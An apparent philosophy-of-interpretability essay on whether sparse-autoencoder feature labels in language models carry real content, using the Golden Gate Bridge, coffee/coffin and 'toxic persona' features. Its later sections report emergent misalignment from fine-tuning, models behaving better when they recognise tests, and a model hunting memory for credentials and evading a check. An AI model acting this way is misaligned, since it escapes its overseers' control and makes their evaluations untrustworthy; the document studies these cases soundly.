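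So what Heemskerk calls content is close to something Egan's theory already includes under another name. They still disagree about error. Encoding and decoding don't obviously determine whether a cell's response to a mask is an error.

Heemskerk concedes that describing the cells as representing faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao give "shape" a precise technical definition but never define "face". By that standard, the feature label "Golden Gate Bridge" would also be a gloss, because labellers take it from everyday language, though "_6 + _9" might not be.

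### Taking something for a sphere

Matthen thinks that content explains why people respond as they do, in addition to why their responses succeed. If C is the pattern of light and shade in his example of the ball, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has learned that spheres roll downhill. She hasn't learned that things with pattern C roll downhill, and she can tell by other means than sight that some of them aren't spheres.
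2. When she sees something with pattern C on a slope, she expects it to roll.
3. The best explanation is that she took it to be a sphere.

The correlation between pattern C and spheres explains why her expectation is usually right, but Matthen argues that it doesn't explain why she has it. He also thinks that "theory proper" draws an artificial line, since cognitive scientists want to understand how organisms perceive their surroundings and not just what they compute.

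In *Explaining Representation*, Egan replies to the published version of Matthen's criticisms. She agrees that theorists need facts about the environment, partly to work out what a mechanism computes, but denies that these facts belong in the description of the mechanism. She also thinks computational theories are supposed to explain how experiences come to be about things, so they shouldn't assume aboutness in the mechanisms that produce those experiences. She adds that anyone who claims a theory distinguishes states by content has to examine actual models and ask what they imply about other circumstances.

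This doesn't quite deal with the ball on the slope. Egan could say that handling a sphere and seeing pattern C both activate the same internal state, which experience has connected with rolling. She could then explain the expectation without saying what the state means. But this explanation depends on two routes leading from the same kind of object to one state, and "sphere" is the natural word for what the routes have in common. The bridge feature is similar, because "the Golden Gate Bridge" is the natural description of what a Greek sentence and a photograph have in common.

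### Why the arithmetic gets things right

Realists can also ask, more generally, why a network gives true answers about bridges and capitals when each step of its arithmetic depends only on the numbers, whatever they mean. If the numbers don't stand for bridges and capitals, the network's success looks like an enormous coincidence.

In animals, Egan attributes the fit between the numbers and the world to natural selection, so she doesn't treat it as a coincidence. In a language model, the fit comes from training. Training adjusted the weights until the arithmetic reproduced what people write, and what people write about bridges is often true. This explains why the arithmetic is enough to predict the output and why the output is often true. A realist can reply that this history gives the network's states their content, and several philosophers have developed versions of that reply.

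One obstacle is that many language models have learned only from text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Since it has never had anything to do with a coconut, they argue, it can't know what messages about coconuts mean. (Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, so it is less isolated than the octopus.)

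### A map inside the network

Structural theories offer a way around the obstacle, because a map can match a place that its owner has never visited. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what it would take for a language model to contain something like a map. For example, the activation vectors for three cities might lie in the same order as the cities do from west to east. Almost any structure matches many others, so the network must also exploit the match. This means that later processing must respond to the relations among the vectors, and the network's success must depend on how closely those relations match the world.

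On this account, the bridge feature could be about the bridge only as part of a group of features, perhaps including those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, whose relations match the relations among the real places. Claude would also have to use those relations in some task, such as describing routes, and do the task worse if researchers distorted them. The features for these landmarks do have similar directions, but that alone doesn't show that Claude uses the similarity.

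The evidence so far comes from other cases. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a language model got from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for "China", the model answered "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of the cases they tried. Chen and colleagues found directions in two models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country.

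Neither result shows that the models exploit a match with the world, because their internal structure might also match the statistics of language. Williams suggests testing cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, text may pair Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry to fit either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

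Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the network's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone heard about it, people would go on writing "Warsaw". A model whose task is to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model whose task is to give true answers would fail. Williams uses training to decide which task a model has. Training on next-token prediction rewards likely text, while later training on people's ratings can reward truth. Chen and colleagues' models had only been trained to predict text, so by his standard they should have been scored on how likely their answers were, rather than on whether they were correct.

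A deflationist could accept the results of all these experiments. If the network did best when its geometry fitted the real capitals, that would be an important fact about how its success depends on the world, and it would belong in the ecological component. But the deflationist would not conclude that the geometry represents the capitals. A model trained first to predict text and then to please raters may not have a single task, in which case theorists would have some choice about what its states are for.

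### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, rely more heavily on training. They hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, has the function of doing so, and influences the output because of that information. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned about it from others. Like other teleological theorists, Coelho Mollo and Millière trace functions to selection.

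The bridge feature would then be about the actual bridge if training had preserved its direction because it helped Claude say true things about the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the clearest source of such functions is the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the model's success depends on how the world is.

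But raters can reward only answers they believe are accurate. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would prefer the answer "Warsaw". Training may therefore have selected states for tracking the facts or for tracking what raters believe, much as evolution may have selected the frog's state for tracking flies or food. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider metaphysical worries about determinate content misguided in a scientific theory. That attitude is reasonable for deciding whether a network represents anything at all, but less satisfactory for deciding whether a particular label is correct.

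They also argue, more cautiously, that learning to predict text can be enough. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways, so a model may predict their descriptions more efficiently if it tracks the situation. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that showed whether each square was empty, belonged to the current player or belonged to the opponent. When they switched a square from one player to the other inside the model, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

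Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. No text determines the state of the Golden Gate Bridge in that way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect similar results only in limited domains. A deflationist would agree that training explains why Othello-GPT has these directions and why they are useful, but would treat "this square is mine" as a convenient summary of what the direction correlates with and how it affects the next move.

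### Meeting every theory's conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, don't choose a theory of content. They collect conditions from the leading theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Internal states carry information about the world. A simple classifier could read the contents of the Othello squares from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent.
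- The states affect what the model does, as the changes to the Othello squares show.
- The states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT can predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could produce.
- Relations among the states mirror relations in the world. After seeing only examples of reds with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues.
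- A process of selection produced the states, since training keeps weights that reduce error.

What it takes for a feature to be about the actual bridge therefore depends on which theory is right. The bridge feature carries information and can affect the output, but nobody has shown what training selected it for. Goldstein and Levinstein count SAEs as further evidence for representation because SAEs are trained without a target property, whereas a classifier trained to find a particular property may pick up something the model never uses. But SAEs also find features with good labels in networks with random weights, so steering is stronger evidence.

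Goldstein and Levinstein also mention less favourable results. Some researchers think Othello-GPT relies on thousands of separate rules of thumb, and other models have learned incoherent maps of cities. They allow that a system can meet these conditions in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

Different theories could assign different contents to a feature that meets every condition. The bridge feature might represent mentions of the bridge on an informational theory, because it tracks those most closely, but the bridge itself on a theory based on selection. The survey is strong evidence that language models contain the kinds of states that theories of content are about. Egan can accept that, because each condition describes a correlation, an effect, a structure or a history, all of which she can mention without saying what the states mean.

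### Whether a single feature has a meaning

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, raises a different doubt, about whether individual features have meaning on their own. Grindrod defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to work this way, since they place words with similar uses close together. Two models with different numbers of dimensions capture the meaning of "king" in the same way to the extent that "king" has the same neighbours in both.

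SAEs suggest a rival view in which features are basic meanings and other meanings are combinations of them. "King" might combine features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader". An SAE does rebuild each activation vector by adding up features, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not make the features parts of the meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns would be interchangeable, and you could rebuild the words from them, but no column would be part of what a word means.

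Actual features don't look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four features of a small SAE contribute noticeably. Their labels concern forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the body. The feature for "grow" alone supplies most of the meaning. An SAE with tens of millions of features has more features than there are words, so nothing constrains it to a small set of basic meanings.

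Grindrod concludes that holism remains tenable after the discovery of features, provided that the features are countable. If that is right, the bridge feature, as a single direction, may not be about the bridge on its own. It would be one of many patterns that help to place the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" among other expressions.

Holism doesn't make the label a gloss in Egan's sense, because a phrase's neighbours don't depend on what anyone wants to explain. A deflationist would describe those neighbours as part of the network's structure. But relations among words don't by themselves connect any word to a bridge in California. To make that connection, a holist still needs something like Williams's exploited match or Coelho Mollo and Millière's history of selection.

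### Whether content adds a prediction

If we knew everything a feature correlates with and everything it does in the network, would knowing its content help us predict anything else?

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case that is awkward for realists, in which someone sets a network's weights at random and happens to get exactly the weights of a trained model. On their account, the trained model's states have content but the copy's states have none, because no training selected them. Yet both networks assign the same probabilities to the next token after every prompt and respond to steering in the same way, so the difference in content doesn't help us predict any difference in what they do.

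One answer is that prediction isn't the only aim of explanation. The copy and the trained model are equally accurate, but the copy is accurate by luck and the trained model isn't, and a good theory should include that difference. The difference is in their training history, though, so a deflationist can cite it too. The realist has to show that describing this history as a source of content explains something that the history alone doesn't.

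The Kraków case presents the same difficulty. If the model's state is about Poland's capital, and not about what people write, then its answer "Warsaw" is now a mistake. But this doesn't tell us whether the model will change its answer, which depends on further training, including whether the raters have heard the news. Williams's proposed experiment does support a prediction, because a network that relies on a match with the real capitals should improve more when researchers tighten that match. However, the prediction comes from the structure's causal role, and a deflationist would make it too.

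Content is more useful in practice, because nobody knows all of a feature's correlations and effects. Twenty passages about the bridge fit many patterns. A researcher who thinks the feature is about the bridge will expect it to respond to photographs of the bridge and Greek sentences about it, while one who thinks the feature is about the English phrase won't. The feature does respond to both, so attributing a content can lead to correct predictions beyond the correlations observed so far. Egan can treat the attribution as a placeholder, since the hypothesis that the feature is active wherever the bridge comes up supports the same predictions without implying anything about error.

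To do better than that hypothesis, a realist would need evidence about which of a feature's activations are mistakes. The network's own corrections seem the most promising source. Suppose the bridge feature became active early in a passage about Alcatraz, and later layers reliably suppressed its effects once the subject was clear, but didn't do so when the passage was about the bridge. That would be a reason, independent of anyone's explanatory interests, to prefer "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco sights". But this pattern of suppression would also be a fact about the feature's causal role, so Egan could include it in the theory proper and still leave the label in the gloss.

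## What is lost if a feature's content is not real

If Egan's account is right for language models, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has no content except what people give it. The feature would still be active on the same texts, and steering it would still make Claude talk about tolls. But people rely on labels to decide whether a network has made a mistake, whether two networks have something in common, which feature to steer, and whether a model knows that somebody is testing it. A content realist can reasonably ask how well labels could still support these decisions.

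### Mistakes about coffins

One Llama feature has the label "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin". If its content is coffee, the feature misrepresents a coffin and the label is right. If its content is the letters "coff", the feature is accurate and the label is wrong. If it has no content, it can't misrepresent anything, and the label is wrong only as a prediction of when the feature will be active.

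A stated task can determine whether a feature has made a mistake, even if the feature has no real content. Suppose a company uses a feature to find the messages about coffee in a batch of 1,000. The feature is active on 90 messages containing the word "coffee" and on 10 about coffins, and it misses 30 that mention only espresso, so it makes 40 mistakes. If a linguist uses the same feature to find messages in that batch containing words that begin with "coff", and those 100 messages are the only ones, it makes no mistakes.

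*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts a definition of representation from Freiesleben (2026) that might seem to avoid the choice. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

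Researchers can test both conditions, but neither concerns what the part does when the concept is absent. Activity on "coffin" therefore doesn't count against the label "coffee", and a single feature could meet the conditions for both "coffee" and "words beginning with 'coff'". The definition helps researchers match features with concepts, but it doesn't distinguish a feature's correct activations from its mistaken ones.

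Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. This gives a realist a standard for judging the output, but not for judging individual features. Suppose a model writes that six people lowered the coffee, instead of the coffin, into the grave. If the feature's content is coffee, the feature was wrong and the error carried through later layers, but if its content is the letters the two words share, the feature was right and later layers completed the word incorrectly. An engineer could find out which change prevents the sentence and still not know which part made the mistake.

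In the actual experiment, the feature helped the model write "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. That was a good continuation, so the feature's activity contributed to success at that task.

If a feature's content is not real, the theory proper still includes bad outputs, false alarms and labels that fail to predict. It loses the idea that a feature can be wrong by a standard nobody has stated. A realist could recover that idea by showing that training preserved the direction because it tracked coffee. The feature's response to coffins would then be an error even if nobody was looking for coffee. For this feature, the effects on spelling suggest otherwise, so both a realist and a deflationist would change the label.

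### When two models share a feature

The researchers who found the coffee feature had no access to Claude's activations, so they tested Anthropic's claims on Llama. Their results are informative about Claude only if different models have similar features, an assumption called universality. In its strong form, the assumption is that all models converge on the same basic units of computation. The researchers adopt the weak form, which is that models with similar tasks, data and designs arrive at similar features.

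It isn't clear what "similar" means here. A direction in Claude and a direction in Llama are lists of numbers in different spaces, so we can't simply measure the angle between them. Comparing labels is also unreliable, because one Llama feature labelled as being about coffee is active on German and Japanese text about the drink, while another with that label is active on "coff".

Researchers can instead give both models the same passages and compare the activations. Here are some invented results for two features labelled "Golden Gate Bridge":

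| Passage about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | 5 |
| Alcatraz | 2 | 0 |
| a red bridge in another country | 0 | 1 |
| a recipe | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 10 and 5 may only be one of scale. Someone who wants an alert for passages about the bridge could use either feature and would say that the models share it. Someone studying how models group landmarks would say that they don't, since A groups the bridge with nearby sights and B groups it with similar bridges. Comparing the effects of steering would reveal more similarities or differences. On Egan's view, once we know all of these, there is no further fact about whether both features represent the bridge.

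A realist will object that two people can both think about Paris even if one associates it with the Louvre and the other with a terrible hotel. This shared content is why they can disagree about Paris instead of talking about different things. In the same way, the two features could have the same content despite their different associations. The deflationist loses this explanation and can say only that the features are alike in some respects. But the realist has to explain which differences are only associations. If A's activity on Alcatraz is part of its content, the two features have different content.

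The problem also arises within a single model, because developers often use one SAE to compare versions from different stages of training. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes training an SAE on one version of the model and checking that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparseness stayed stable on others. This is good evidence that the same directions remain useful for describing the activations, but it doesn't show that each direction still does the same thing.

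In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. This made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how active a feature was. Such a feature keeps its direction, its index number and usually its label. For a deflationist, whether it also keeps its content depends on whether we care more about what activates it or what it does. In any case, anyone who uses feature labels to monitor a model should check the features' effects again after further training.

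### Steering a toxic persona

When researchers steer a model with a feature, they replace the activation vector x with x + s·d, where d is the feature's direction and s is the strength. The label isn't in the formula, so it can't affect the result. For example, in OpenAI's work on a "toxic persona" feature, the researchers found out what the feature did before they named it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct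 or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made it misaligned. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured every feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning, and numbered the features by how much their activation had increased.
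2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that elicited the most misaligned behaviour.
3. They tried each of the 40 at several strengths, allowing at most 10 percent of the answers to become incoherent. This left 10 features with the strongest effects.
4. They examined the passages that activated these 10 features and labelled them.

Feature 10 had the largest effect. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed those answers. The change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose only when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

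None of these results depends on what the feature represents. The grader had to recognise malicious answers, but those answers are the model's output, and Egan allows scientists to describe what they want to explain in intentional terms.

Wang and colleagues labelled the feature "toxic persona" for several reasons. The passages that activated it most strongly were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature promoted words about killing and executions, and steering towards it made GPT-4o sound like a comic villain. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

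The idea of a persona then led the researchers to compare jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character with other jailbreaks and with harmless prompts. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a random harmless prompt 96 percent of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93 percent of the time. This is good evidence against the label "jailbreaks", but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that the feature represents a character rather than a trait, because cruel characters and cruelty tend to appear in the same passages.

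Content seems to matter more in their explanation of why the misalignment spreads. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a character who would give such advice, which also brings out the character's other habits. A realist might say that without the character, it is a coincidence that the same direction promotes both bad car advice and bank robbery.

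It is no coincidence if the two go together in the training text. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the feature, it became better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. Fine-tuning can therefore fit bad advice by strengthening this direction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models by searching a million web documents from a training corpus. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Steering single features gave misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in models that had been well behaved.

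Facts about which things tend to occur together in stories are facts about the text, so they belong to the ecological component. The theory proper can therefore keep the explanation, and "toxic persona" summarises it efficiently. A realist can reply that these same facts make the feature represent a villain, but then the label supports no predictions beyond those the facts already support.

The label can mislead someone who takes the feature for a general detector of bad behaviour. Some models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary human writing gave mildly misaligned and often half-garbled answers, although feature 10 was not very active in them. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature made it recommend more illegal actions but did not increase its factual errors.

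A label can even suggest the opposite of what steering does. In one session, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature whose label described unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model searched less because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Steering in the other direction also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means.

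In some other cases, moderate amplification encouraged the bad action, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Anthropic's explanation is that such features encode a negative connotation as well as the action. This is a sensible revision of the label, but the researchers needed the steering results to arrive at it. A graph of behaviour against steering strength would be more useful for controlling the model than either version of the label.

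### Known and unknown concepts

Labels matter more when somebody uses them to choose a feature. Two large comparisons from 2025 suggest that there are better ways to detect happy tweets than finding the feature labelled "happiness" and seeing when it is active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations and on SAE features, then compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE features gave no advantage, even when data were scarce or some of the answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and four simple methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. One of the four was to ask a language model whether the concept was present. They also tried to steer the model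 to give fluent answers that were relevant to the user's question and included a given concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than raising the SAE feature that best predicted the concept.

Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after results like these. They think a classifier that can use the whole activation vector has an advantage in detection because an SAE rebuilds the vector imperfectly, so its features contain less information. For steering, prompting is usually enough because developers have already trained language models to follow instructions.

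They defend SAEs by arguing that all these tests used concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For instance, researchers might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE can supply a list of candidates, such as protests, economic inequality or cats, and the researchers can then test which ones predict clicks. The toxic persona study is another example. Wang and colleagues knew that the models misbehaved, but not that a feature most active on villains' quotations would be so strongly linked to it.

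The distinction explains the mixed results well, and it also affects how accurate a label must be. Someone who uses the "happiness" feature as a detector needs it to be active on happiness and little else. Someone who gets the idea of "protests" from a label can check it by reading the headlines, without using the SAE again, so the label is useful even if the feature detects protests poorly. A realist can agree with this, but this use of labels does not require content realism.

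### What Claude knows about being tested

The loss looks more serious when a label supports a claim about a model's mind. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on invented situations that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it wrote this. The researchers worried that it might also recognise tests without saying so, and that if it did, its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

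They compared an early version of the model with the final one and picked out four features that had become more active on the tests. Two were labeled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". Of the other two, one had a label about fiction and the other a label about the rationalist movement and AI safety.

A language model wrote most of the SAE's labels, but people had replaced its labels for these four features. None of the four replacements mentions being tested. The researchers made a further interpretation when they treated the features as related to "evaluation awareness".

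They then suppressed these features, six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions they had built from pairs of contrasting prompts. On a set of 100 tempting situations, the normal model mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases. Ten randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the mentions and caused no misbehaviour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of cases without any steering.

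The results were weaker elsewhere. In 50 situations involving research sabotage, suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases, and on a test about financial crimes it led to none. Anthropic also found that the four features predicted what an early version would do without steering only slightly better than chance.

The experiments and the labels support different statements:

| Evidence | Without the labels | With the labels |
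|---|---|---|
| Comparison of versions | Four directions became more active on the tests | Claude's sense that the tests were artificial grew stronger |
| Suppression | Some directions help to prevent misbehaviour on one set of tests | Claude behaves well partly because it recognises a test |
| Runs without steering | The directions weakly predict misbehaviour | Awareness of tests explains a little of the variation |

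The right-hand column may well be true, but "fake or suspicious content" can be read another way. The feature promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", and many of the tests involve fraud or a cover-up. If the feature helps Claude notice dishonesty, suppressing it could make Claude behave worse in a real office too, and Claude's good behaviour in the tests wouldn't depend on thinking that the office was invented.

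Anthropic considers the related possibility that the directions mix awareness of tests with good behaviour itself. It thinks this is less likely, partly because the passages that activate the features have no apparent connection to ethics. That is weak support, since a feature's activating passages can be a poor guide to its effects. Anthropic also mentions that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The random features make this less likely but don't rule it out.

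Researchers can state the practical worry without the word "awareness". If a direction helps to prevent misbehaviour and is much less active in ordinary use than in tests, the tests will make the model look safer than it is. Researchers can check both conditions without deciding what the direction means. Anthropic later made part of this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, using a model trained to describe activations in words. Counting both these descriptions and Mythos Preview's own statements, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of turns in its behavioural audits and about 0.3 percent in the company's own coding sessions.

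Egan's view also doesn't imply that Claude can't recognise a test. A model that keeps pointing out tests has a capacity that needs explaining, and it is natural to describe it as recognising them. These features might contribute to that specific capacity, whereas the bridge feature had no such capacity to contribute to. But the deflationist loses any straightforward way to get from a label to an unspoken thought, because when the model writes nothing about tests, there is no statement to compare with the label. A realist can say that the thought is either there or not, regardless of what anyone has reason to say. That is an advantage if the realist can also explain how to tell, but the label "fake or suspicious content" doesn't settle whether the thought is there.

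More recent system cards contain bolder examples. During one task, Claude Mythos Preview needed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Anthropic treated this as a case of the model representing its own action as morally wrong. In another session, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the researchers concluded only that the model was tracking its evasion of a check, not that it thought the evasion was wrong. The activation descriptions from that session suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The second reading is more careful, and the researchers could have read the first case the same way.

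In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive". By November, the company was scoring audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge assigns the score. Forty-three percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, which means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice.

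cheema complains that the system card offers little estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is stronger if labels are glosses. The 43 percent is then a count of transcripts that a judge found natural to interpret in a certain way, and only an intervention could show how many of the choices would have been different.

### How to report a label

If a label is a gloss, researchers can still publish it, but a reader needs to know what it summarises and for what purpose. An entry for one of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 features might look like this:

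| | Feature 462980 |
|---|---|
| Label | fake or suspicious content, chosen by a person |
| Task | explaining Claude's conduct in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave |
| Activation range | strong on false statements and made-up terms; average activation on the tests rose during training |
| Causal effects | promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious"; suppressing it reduces mentions of being tested and increases several kinds of misconduct in audits |
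| Rival labels | signs of fraud; an invented situation; a test of the model |

The task comes first because it determines which activations count as mistakes. Williams and colleagues note that, on many philosophical accounts, the search for a mechanism begins by describing what the mechanism is supposed to explain. A feature with no known task can still have a useful label, but no one should use that label to judge which activations are mistakes.

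The entry should report how often the label fits at low, medium and high activations, and how often the feature is inactive on text that fits the label. A few striking passages aren't enough to show this. The entry should also name the versions of the model and the SAE, since the features and their effects can change between versions.

A feature's effects need their own entry because readers can't infer them from the passages. Researchers should report the steering strengths they tried, how much of the output became incoherent, and what happened when they steered random features by the same amount. Describing what the feature does at its ordinary strength also helps.

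Researchers are most likely to leave out rival labels, many of which are testable. For example, they could compare feature 462980's activity on genuine court records about fraud with its activity on cheerful stories about dragons. If it is active on the court records but not on the stories, "signs of fraud" is the better label, and the claim about evaluation awareness needs other support. Sometimes two labels fit all the results equally well, as "coffee" and "mentions of coffee" might. Researchers can then print both and explain why they prefer one, and a reader with a different purpose can use the other.
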